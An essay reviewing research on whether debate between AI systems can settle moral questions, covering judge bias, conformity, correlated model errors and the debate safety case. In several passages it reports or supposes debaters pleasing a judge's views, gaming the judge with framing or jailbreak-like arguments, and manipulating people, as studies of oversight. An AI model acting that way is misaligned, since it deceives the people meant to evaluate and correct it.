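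Conformity can also turn a small bias into a large one. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) compares debating models to particles in a magnet, which tend to line up with their neighbors. If each model leans slightly towards one answer, tends to follow the others and rarely answers at random, the whole group can settle on that answer. Groups of different models were less prone to this. The experiments used two artificial and two realistic tasks and reduced every answer to one of two options, so they don't show how strong the effect would be in a long moral argument. But they do give a reason why models that agree may not have reached their answers independently.

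### Judges who decide without a right answer

The debate game relies on a judge rather than on agreement between debaters. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested it on questions with no agreed answer, beginning with 300. Two hundred came from a set of moral scenarios by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), which includes both ambiguous scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie, and scenarios where the right choice is fairly obvious. The rest were moral cases from cognitive science and contentious questions such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity.

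Before any debate began, Carro and colleagues asked four models for their own answer to each question five times, then again with the question reworded. They discarded every question on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which removed more than half and left 145. The remaining questions are presumably easier than average, so the experiment may make moral verdicts look steadier than they are.

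The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each made three statements of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. In one version the debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both sides of every question. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the answer they had given before the debate.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, also a language model, may have shared the debaters' original views. A debater arguing for its own answer would then usually have been arguing for the judge's too. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's views in advance, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

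Carro and colleagues also found that, over repeated debates on the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85 percent of the time, whichever models were arguing. They suggest that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. When they had GPT-5 compare individual arguments, it rated those that went against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. So debaters seem to have lost with the better-written arguments, as we would expect if the judge's decisions depended more on the conclusion than on the case for it.

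The debaters also tried to please the judge. Before some of the debates, they read an invented description of a judge whose views clashed with their own, such as one who was vindictive and favored vigilante justice. They often chose to defend the side this judge would like, but rarely abandoned their own answer when they had no description. A debater trained to win might therefore study the judge's moral views more closely than the moral question, and give the judge better arguments for what they already believe.

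When the debaters took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. The second speaker had the advantage of a last word that nobody could reply to, but the choice of sides may also have contributed. If the first speaker picked the side that suited the invented judge, the second speaker got the side that most models, perhaps including the real judge, preferred.

These results show that one judge reached mostly stable verdicts, which could be because the arguments were good, the questions were easy or the judge had already decided. They don't show that argument can't settle moral questions. The moral scenarios also tend to set familiar rules against each other. For instance, when keeping a promise conflicted with obeying the law, the models consistently chose the law. Philosophers disagree about such cases too, but usually because they disagree about what makes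 the rules binding, and a debate about a white lie may never address that question.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) examines questions much closer to philosophers' own, for which no proof is available and better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. In its main experiment, two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini debated whether free will exists. One reasoned as an empiricist, who trusts observation, and the other as a supernaturalist, who accepts realities beyond nature. In each of five rounds, each copy attacked particular claims the other had made and defended its own. An adjudicator ruled on every exchange, and then both copies revised their positions.

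The adjudicator scored each side from 0 to 1 on logic (L) and on ethics (E), and combined the scores using weights that add up to 1:

total = w × L + (1 − w) × E

An attack succeeded if its total exceeded the defender's by a set margin. Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates under each of three settings, always from the same opening positions. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator considered only logic or both logic and deontological ethics. The supernaturalist did better when the adjudicator considered only deontological ethics, although the arguments were similar.

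This resembles the case of Carol and Dan, who heard the same debate about the footbridge and picked different winners. However, the experiment's design partly produced this result, because the researchers told the adjudicator which standard to apply. A deontological standard is also an odd way to decide whether free will exists, because the answer shouldn't depend on our duties. A more revealing experiment would use adjudicators who start with different moral views but are free to change them, and check whether five rounds of argument bring their verdicts closer together.

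Giovannelli and Kent also added a third debater, which reasoned from the character of lived experience. Each debater's final position then varied less from one run to the next. This made the debates' outcomes more predictable, but the three debaters could still have predictably disagreed. The researchers also ran one debate on whether AI systems should have rights and one on whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations, but a single debate on each question can't show whether the verdict would be stable.

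The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains why a better debating method might not fix this. To know which considerations are relevant, debaters have to know what the judge values, but people value different things and can be wrong about what they want. Ideally the verdict would come from the person the judge would become after full reflection, but that person doesn't exist to give feedback. The speaker, whose research supports debate on factual questions, says researchers have no idea how to get from the judge's current views to that ideal verdict. He proposes experiments in which an AI system helps people reflect and they later judge whether their new view is an improvement, though he accepts that a system could manipulate them into thinking it is.

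### Questions that have known answers

The experiments on factual questions fit the earlier observation that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reviews the results up to late 2024. In the first experiment, judges answered questions about a short story they hadn't read, and they did better after hearing two human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. In early 2024 another team found the same with AI debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. A team at DeepMind found no such benefit on exam-style questions with no text to consult. Other researchers drop the judge and let several models discuss a question. Giovannelli and Kent report that such discussions often do no better than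 a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes conflicting theoretical results about them. One proof shows that discussion converges on the truth if it starts from a correct answer, while another analysis shows that discussion among similar models that share information equally should not be expected to bring them any closer to it.

Judges have no reason to prefer one answer in advance when the questions are about short stories, but they often do when the questions are moral, so an experiment with people who already had strong opinions is more relevant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it. These judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against published research,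 such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds and cited their sources, and the judge could question them. For comparison, the judges also assessed claims with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Each method had 448 sessions. The percentages of correct answers were:

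| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges who accepted the consensus and judges who were skeptical of it both became about seven points more accurate after a debate. This is encouraging, since the skeptics could have dismissed whichever debater contradicted them. Judges who accepted the consensus ended up 15 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but about half of that difference arose because the adviser made them less accurate. For skeptics, the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance.

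More confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 61.5 percent of the least confident switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 33.3 percent of the most confident. People often hold their moral views with great confidence, so we might expect debate to change those views less. Rahman and colleagues compared opinions only before and after each session, so their results don't show whether judges changed their minds back and forth during it.

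The debaters in this experiment could cite research that settled the question, but no debater could cite research that settles whether a promise outweighs several lives. The experiment therefore supports using debate for the factual parts of a moral dispute, even among people who would rather not believe the facts.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with AI judges that had similar profiles and beliefs. The AI judges were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the humans. This is good news for factual questions, but a difference between AI and human judges would be hard to interpret on a moral question. The debate game uses a model that is supposed to predict what a person would decide. If the model decided differently, nobody could check whether it had improved on the person's judgment or misrepresented it.

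### Moral reasoning under questioning

Even if debaters don't agree, debate might expose arguments that fall apart when someone examines them. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models' moral arguments hold up. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads a dilemma, reasons about it and justifies a verdict.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. Each type comes with standard critical questions, which the judge adapts to the dilemma.
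3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models rate whether the answers are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

Nine models took this test on 200 of the ambiguous scenarios by Scherrer and colleagues. Some, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were more recent than the models in the debate experiments. About 18 percent of the defenses failed on at least one measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed 54.8 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3, which failed 50.6 percent of the time, produced two thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed 1 percent of the time.

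Only about 2 percent of the defenses contradicted or abandoned the original argument. More often, a model qualified its claim until the remaining reasons no longer seemed sufficient. This counts as a weakness in the ratings, but it could also be honest. If the woman's critics ask what happens when the club is about to close, "it depends" may be a better answer than a firm one. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine with their method whether a model was right to narrow its claim.

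The experiment measures how well a model defends its verdict, not whether different models reach the same one. By design, consequentialist and deontological arguments can both get high marks, and no common type of argument did much worse than the others. A supporter of the method explanation would expect this, since on that explanation a skilled arguer can defend almost any moral position. But the same result would appear if the judges were too generous to notice weak arguments. The judges also marked every answer without hearing from an opponent who wanted to find its flaws.

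In at least a fifth of cases, a model's public justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning that preceded its verdict. Appeals to consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning (16 percent compared with 8). A judge might therefore refute a debater's stated argument without addressing the one that led to its answer. Philosophers' stated arguments may also differ from what led to their judgments, if Schwitzgebel is right that they choose principles to fit those judgments, but in some AI systems researchers can at least compare the reasoning with the justification. They couldn't do this for GPT-5.4, the model with the best score, because its reasoning was encrypted.

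### How language models answer philosophers' questions

According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the philosopher David Freeborn gave a range of AI models the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which philosophers had taken. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers, even though companies market some of them as very different in outlook. For example, the models favored vegetarian or vegan diets, while the most common answer among philosophers was that eating meat is permissible.

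Freeborn suggests that training data and built-in instructions may explain the models' answers, and advises caution about calling those answers beliefs. A model may be playing a role, and its answers may change if the user pushes back. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test of five older models, the prompt asked how they would answer the survey questions "if you had opinions on them", which invites a model to answer as an invented philosopher.

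Models also seem to underestimate how much real philosophers disagree. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked them to answer the survey as each person would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the philosophers' actual answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, which was 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' variances of 0.026 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to ten of the questions did not vary at all.

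The models relied heavily on stereotypes about specialists. Among the real philosophers, the strongest correlation between a feature of someone's profile and one of their views was 0.57, but GPT-5.1 produced a correlation of 0.93 between specializing in the philosophy of biology and thinking that personal identity is biological. Capital punishment was among the five questions on which the models' predictions were least accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the philosophers answered only 19 percent of the questions, while the models answered 36 to 70 percent. However, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) found a similar pattern with 30 statements about the philosophy of science. The models' average answers were close to human philosophers' averages, but the humans' answers varied more.

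These surveys complicate any test of whether debate produces convergence. If two models both oppose eating meat before they debate, the debate didn't cause their agreement. Experimenters would need to record each model's answers beforehand and focus on questions where the models differ. They would also need real people with opposed moral views as judges, because a model imitating those people would probably make their views look more alike than they are.

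## Whether agreement between AI debaters would be evidence of moral truth

Suppose AI debaters come to agree about the rowing club. Whichever systems debate the case, both conclude that the woman should give her friend's savings to the clinic. Should she believe them?

They may have found the right answer. But they may also agree because they learned from the same texts and picked up their developers' values, because they learned what persuades the judge, or because the rules of the exchange push any two systems together. The transcripts could look much the same in each case, so experimenters would have to change something and see whether the agreement survives:

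| Why the debaters agree | What to change | Result if this explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| They share training data and developers' values | Use models trained on different texts by people with different moral views | They agree less |
| They learned what persuades the judge | Retrain the same models with judges who hold other values | They agree on a different answer |
| The protocol forces agreement | Let each model work on the question alone | They stay apart |
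| They found the truth | Make all three changes | They still reach the same answer |

The truth explanation gains support only as the others fail, because nobody can compare the debaters' answer with the moral facts directly.

### Agreement that comes from the format or the judge

The effect of the protocol is the easiest to test. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared groups of AI agents that debated with groups whose members only reflected on their own answers. Among groups that began in disagreement, 94 to 99 percent of those that debated were unanimous by the twelfth round, compared with about 36 percent of those that only reflected. Many groups began split two to one. When debate made these groups unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer on 73 to 83 percent of questions, and that majority was sometimes wrong.

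AI debaters in the minority who change their answer may have heard good arguments, or they may just have noticed that they were outnumbered. To distinguish these cases, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) has each model reconsider its answer alone, then after seeing only the others' answers, and then after seeing their answers with reasons. On a set of exam questions, models that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone adopted another model's answer 29 percent of the time after seeing it without reasons. Tests of moral debate should subtract changes like these. A change that happens only when the model sees the reasons is better evidence that the arguments persuaded it, although bad arguments can persuade too.

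A model may also say it agrees without having changed much internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of models that had given in to a majority. In three of the four models tested, it could still detect the intermediate fact the model had used to work out its original answer. This is a reason not to assume that every model that gives in has been persuaded. It doesn't prove that the models still believed their original answers, since a person who has changed their mind also remembers their old reasons.

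These were discussions without a judge. In the debate game, debaters commit to their answers, so if they agree, it is because both expected the judge to favor the same answer. Forethought thinks that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird. A debater who defended it would then tend to lose, and training would lead both debaters to a more comfortable view. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein) discussed a similar danger, that people who reject any moral conclusion they find weird could lock in something mediocre.

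To test for this, experimenters could train copies of one system with two groups of judges, one that tends to put promises first and one that tends to put lives first. If the copies trained with the first group settle on the club and those trained with the second settle on the clinic, they have probably learned what their judges favor. If both sets of copies settle on the clinic, the difference between the groups can't explain the agreement, but a prejudice that both groups share still might.

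### What a thousand copies are worth

Suppose a thousand copies of one model all favor the clinic, and each copy is right about such questions 70 percent of the time. If they judged independently, about 300 of them would usually be wrong, so a unanimous verdict suggests that their judgments are not independent.

Now suppose that the copies' shared training leads them all to the same answer on 90 percent of questions, and that each copy judges independently on the other 10 percent. A thousand independent judgments would almost never be unanimous, so shared training must have fixed the answer about the clinic. That answer therefore has a 70 percent chance of being right, the same as if the woman had asked one copy.

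Statisticians have a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example r is 0.9, and the results for this and some other values are:

| Average correlation between errors | What three judges are worth | What a thousand judges are worth |
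|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/r, however many judges there are. The effective number measures how much independent information the group provides, but doesn't by itself predict how often a majority will be right.

The value 0.56 comes from an experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. The models come from three different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

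Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their nine votes were worth about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar ability would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Unanimity was still some evidence that an answer was correct, because the majority was right on only 72 percent of all questions.

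Models from different companies may make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests that these arise from overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Stronger debaters might therefore agree more often even where they are wrong, so an increase in agreement would not be enough to confirm the limits explanation.

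Mixing strong and weak models may help more than mixing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were also wrong much more often, and it would be odd to trust a moral verdict more because weaker reasoners agreed with it. Mixing model families also makes some difference. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked labels for products sold online, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

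All of these figures come from tasks with known answers. To calculate r, researchers have to know which answers were wrong, and nobody has an answer key for the central questions of ethics. They can only use factual tasks to estimate r for moral questions, where the true value might well be higher because developers deliberately shape what their models say about right and wrong.

Models can also inherit errors that most people share. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral track record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. If someone in 1700 had trained a hundred models on the books of the time, the models would probably have agreed that slavery was acceptable.

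How much it matters that AI debaters all learned from human writing depends on what makes a moral answer right. A moral realist should be most impressed by agreement between minds that have nothing in common. Forethought asks whether aliens and AIs would reach the same ethical views as humans from very different starting points, but we can't find out from models trained on human writing. Someone who thinks the right answer is whatever people would endorse on reflection has less reason to worry about this shared training. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse, whether or not it is objectively correct. On that view, models are supposed to learn from human writing, and the worry is that they will absorb one company's values, or prejudices that people would give up if they thought about them.

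### Testing debate where the answers are known

Researchers test debate on questions with known answers, but people want to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. The usual way around this is sandwiching, which Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Researchers choose a task that experts can do and the judge can't, then check whether debate brings the judge up to the experts' level. In the experiments with short stories, the expert was someone who had read the story. If debate can do this for non-experts, perhaps it can also raise experts to a level nobody has reached.

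In ethics it is unclear who the expert would be. Ethicists could fill the role on questions where most of them agree, such as capital punishment. But if debate moved ordinary judges towards the ethicists' view, we would learn only that debate spreads that view, which might partly be a product of ethicists' politics. Ethicists have no majority view on normative theory, so they could not fill the role there.

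Buhl and colleagues face this problem in their safety case for debate. They compare a real debate with an imaginary one that covers the whole tree of arguments, with a human (or a model of a human) judging the end of every branch. If training goes well, the real debate gives nearly the same answers as the imaginary one. Those answers will be true only if the imaginary debate finds the truth. That requires what they call "good human input", which means that the judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of questions they are given in debates. Random mistakes should cancel out over training, but mistakes in the same direction will not.

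Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting this assumption with trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can check the judges' verdicts. The main objection, which they acknowledge, is that people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly in subjects where nobody can check their verdicts. Researchers can look for known biases in those subjects but may miss others, and it is unclear how much bias is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their case to establish, even though the case covers only AI research, where they expect moral and emotional bias to be less of a problem.

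Other subjects can work around a lack of quick feedback. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2040, but we can check the same forecaster's predictions about last year. Carlsmith points out that ethics never provides feedback of this kind. We can find out which moral views later became the consensus, but that doesn't show that the consensus is right.

Some philosophers would deny that ethics is so unusual. The 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes the view of Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, that philosophy is a science. On his view, it isn't a *natural* science, and neither is mathematics, but its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. He thinks it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than the visions of a few geniuses. If he is right, AI systems that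 can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, and success with debate in science would be good evidence about debate in ethics.

The post's author thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Dai finds it suspicious that the same AI methods should work equally well in science and philosophy, since we understand scientific method much better than philosophical method. A commenter on the post asks why we have formal accounts of mathematical and scientific reasoning, however imperfect, but nothing remotely like them for philosophy. Williamson's view also makes the lack of convergence in philosophy harder to explain, because a science more than two thousand years old should have settled more of its big questions.

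### Judges in unfamiliar territory

In 2025, Dai and Geoffrey Irving discussed the assumption of good human input in the comments under an online version of the safety case. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on ("out of distribution" inputs), and Dai thinks people can too. Debaters searching for ways to win may present a judge with a kind of question the judge has never considered. The judge may then give a confused answer or need a very long time to think. A debater might even find an argument that gets past the judge's normal defenses, as a jailbreak does with a chatbot. Dai was also concerned about training, when the debaters would be learning from the verdicts of confused people.

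Irving broadly agreed, and described a plan to assume only that people are right most of the time on a natural range of questions, and to look for rules under which a debate ends in a verdict of uncertainty if it takes the judge too far outside that range. Irving accepted that the method won't be competitive with alternatives if the questions on which people need advice force debates too far outside the range, and Dai replied that this was the worry.

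Many moral questions about the future seem likely to be like that. Forethought mentions that people might design digital minds never to complain, and even to enjoy their servitude. People have no experience of judging whether such servitude is wrong. Under Irving's plan, a debate about it should probably end by reporting uncertainty. That would be honest, but people would still have to decide whether to make such minds.

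Irving also suggested expressing part of a subject in formal rules, so that less would depend on human judgment. Dai objected that philosophy moves too slowly for anyone to quickly become confident that such rules are correct, and that formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked good until people examined them closely. Irving responded with a comparison to Newton's physics, whose limits are known. Dai asked whether anyone could identify the limits of a philosophical theory, and imagined the trouble we would be in if an AI system had to use Newton's theory to answer every question in physics.

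Irving accepted that relying on a limited theory would cap what people could get from AI systems. The systems might have a better theory that people could not safely use. Irving thought people might succeed anyway, unless success required perfect answers, as it could in a contest between rival AI systems.

Physicists found the limits of Newton's theory partly because its predictions didn't fit their measurements. In ethics, the nearest thing to a measurement is an intuition about a case, such as that it is wrong to take one person's organs to save five others. Some philosophers conclude that consequentialism fails in such cases, and others that the intuition is unreliable there. Debaters could argue about where a moral theory stops working, but the judge might be no better at settling that than the original question.

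Another participant in the discussion thought Dai was conflating two kinds of question. Some have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and these occur in technical subjects as well as in philosophy. Others have no true answer, so people have to weigh their intuitions and decide what they want to do. This participant put ethics in the second group. If that is correct, agreement between debaters can't be evidence of moral truth, but it could still be evidence of what people would decide after much thought.

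In a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith starts, much as Dai does, from the premise that AI systems will constantly have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become *capable* of doing this as humans would want, but thinks it will be harder to make them *disposed* to do so. For example, a system may be able to predict that people will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it is presented. The system then can't ask what they think without influencing them. Two AI debaters might both be able to predict this about their judge, and compete over how the question is presented.

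But Carlsmith doesn't think people must solve philosophy before they can use such systems safely. Most philosophical mistakes can be corrected later, and it takes no subtle reasoning to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Even without an agreed set of correct moral answers, researchers could test AI debate by withholding part of history from a model. They could train a model only on texts from before 1750, have copies of it debate slavery, and see whether the copies come up with the arguments that abolitionists later made. If they did, that would strongly suggest that debate can produce those arguments without petitions, revolts and wars.

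The experiment would be hard to control. The judge would also have to be ignorant of later ideas, since a modern judge would reward modern conclusions. Old texts contain scattered objections to slavery, so the debaters might repeat those instead of inventing their own arguments.

A deeper problem is that the experimenters would count reaching our own view as success. Forethought points out that past values were bound to lead to ours, since ours are the ones we ended up with, and that we naturally see the change as an improvement. Perhaps our values spread because they suit industrial economies, or because trading partners have reasons to conform. They might have been much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. So the test is most useful for a case like slavery, where hardly anyone doubts the answer.

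The experiment also needs a control, such as eugenics, which many educated people accepted early in the twentieth century and most people now reject. If debate led a model trained on texts up to 1880 to endorse eugenics as readily as it led the other model to endorse abolition, debate would only be a way to predict what people would believe next.

Researchers could also vary the debaters' ability, as they did in the short-story experiments. In ethics we can't measure the judges' accuracy, but we can give the stronger debater to each side in turn. Suppose the stronger debater wins 80 percent of the time, whether it defends the clinic or the club. Then skill decides the debates, and agreement among judges who all heard the stronger debater argue for the clinic would mean little. If the clinic instead wins 90 percent of the time with the stronger debater and 70 percent with the weaker one, something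 besides skill favors the clinic. It could be the truth or the judges' prejudice, so experimenters would need to repeat the test with judges who start out favoring the club.

Agreement between differently trained models would be stronger evidence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems on the moral questions where they agree, and describes a plan by Carl Shulman for choosing the systems. Developers would train several that form beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuition, while another might put more weight on simplicity. The developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask the best performers about philosophy.

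The plan is attractive partly because it doesn't select systems for their moral opinions, so they are under less pressure to learn what moral judges like. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that good moral reasoning may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and a physics test won't select for those. Systems that reason differently might also have absorbed the same moral intuitions from the same texts.

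Telling copies of one model to play different roles is a poor substitute for training different models. According to *TRACE* (2026), an extra agent can add evidence only to the extent that it differs from the others, and it is an open problem when assigned roles can replace different starting views. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they can, because groups of agents given different evidence and starting positions often ended their discussions with the view that the underlying model would have given if asked directly.

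Researchers could also check whether verdicts stay the same as models improve. A verdict that survives five generations of stronger debaters deserves more trust than one that changes with every new model, but the generations aren't independent, because each learns from much of the same text as the last. They would be even less independent under Bentham's Bulldog's other main proposal, in which philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and the best systems would then grade the next generation. If the original graders had a blind spot, every later generation might inherit it. And if Dai is right that there is no signal when philosophical inquiry has finished, even a verdict that has lasted for decades may change.

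### What a truthful system could tell us

Some people argue that a truthful AI system would solve the whole problem of alignment, because we could ask it what to do. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael calls this a motte-and-bailey argument. According to Michael, its supporters defend the modest claim that debate can lead to any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach, but then rely on the bolder claim that the system will truthfully answer questions about what someone ought to do.

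Michael objects that developers have no way to reward the right answers to such questions. A supervisor can check whether a system followed the woman's instructions, but not whether she asked for what she wanted. A realist might reply that a truthful system gives true answers to moral questions by definition. But developers would still have to produce such a system, and they could observe its truthfulness only on questions whose answers they can check.

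AI systems might instead help people reflect until they know what they want. Forethought imagines advisers that could simulate each person thinking for millions of years, from many starting points and in many ways. It expects people to agree more about facts and make fewer logical errors as a result. But someone has to decide how to conduct the reflection, including how much weight to give intuitions, how to resolve inconsistencies and how far a person may move from their original views. Agreement that persisted however these choices were made would surprise an anti-realist and be some evidence for moral realism, provided that the advisers didn't get their starting intuitions from the same place.

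People might not accept the results anyway. Politicians usually choose advisers who already share their outlook, and Forethought suspects that many people would see their idealized self as "an undesirably alien creature". A judge who felt that way might vote for the rowing club even if they fully expected to favor the clinic after a million years of thought.
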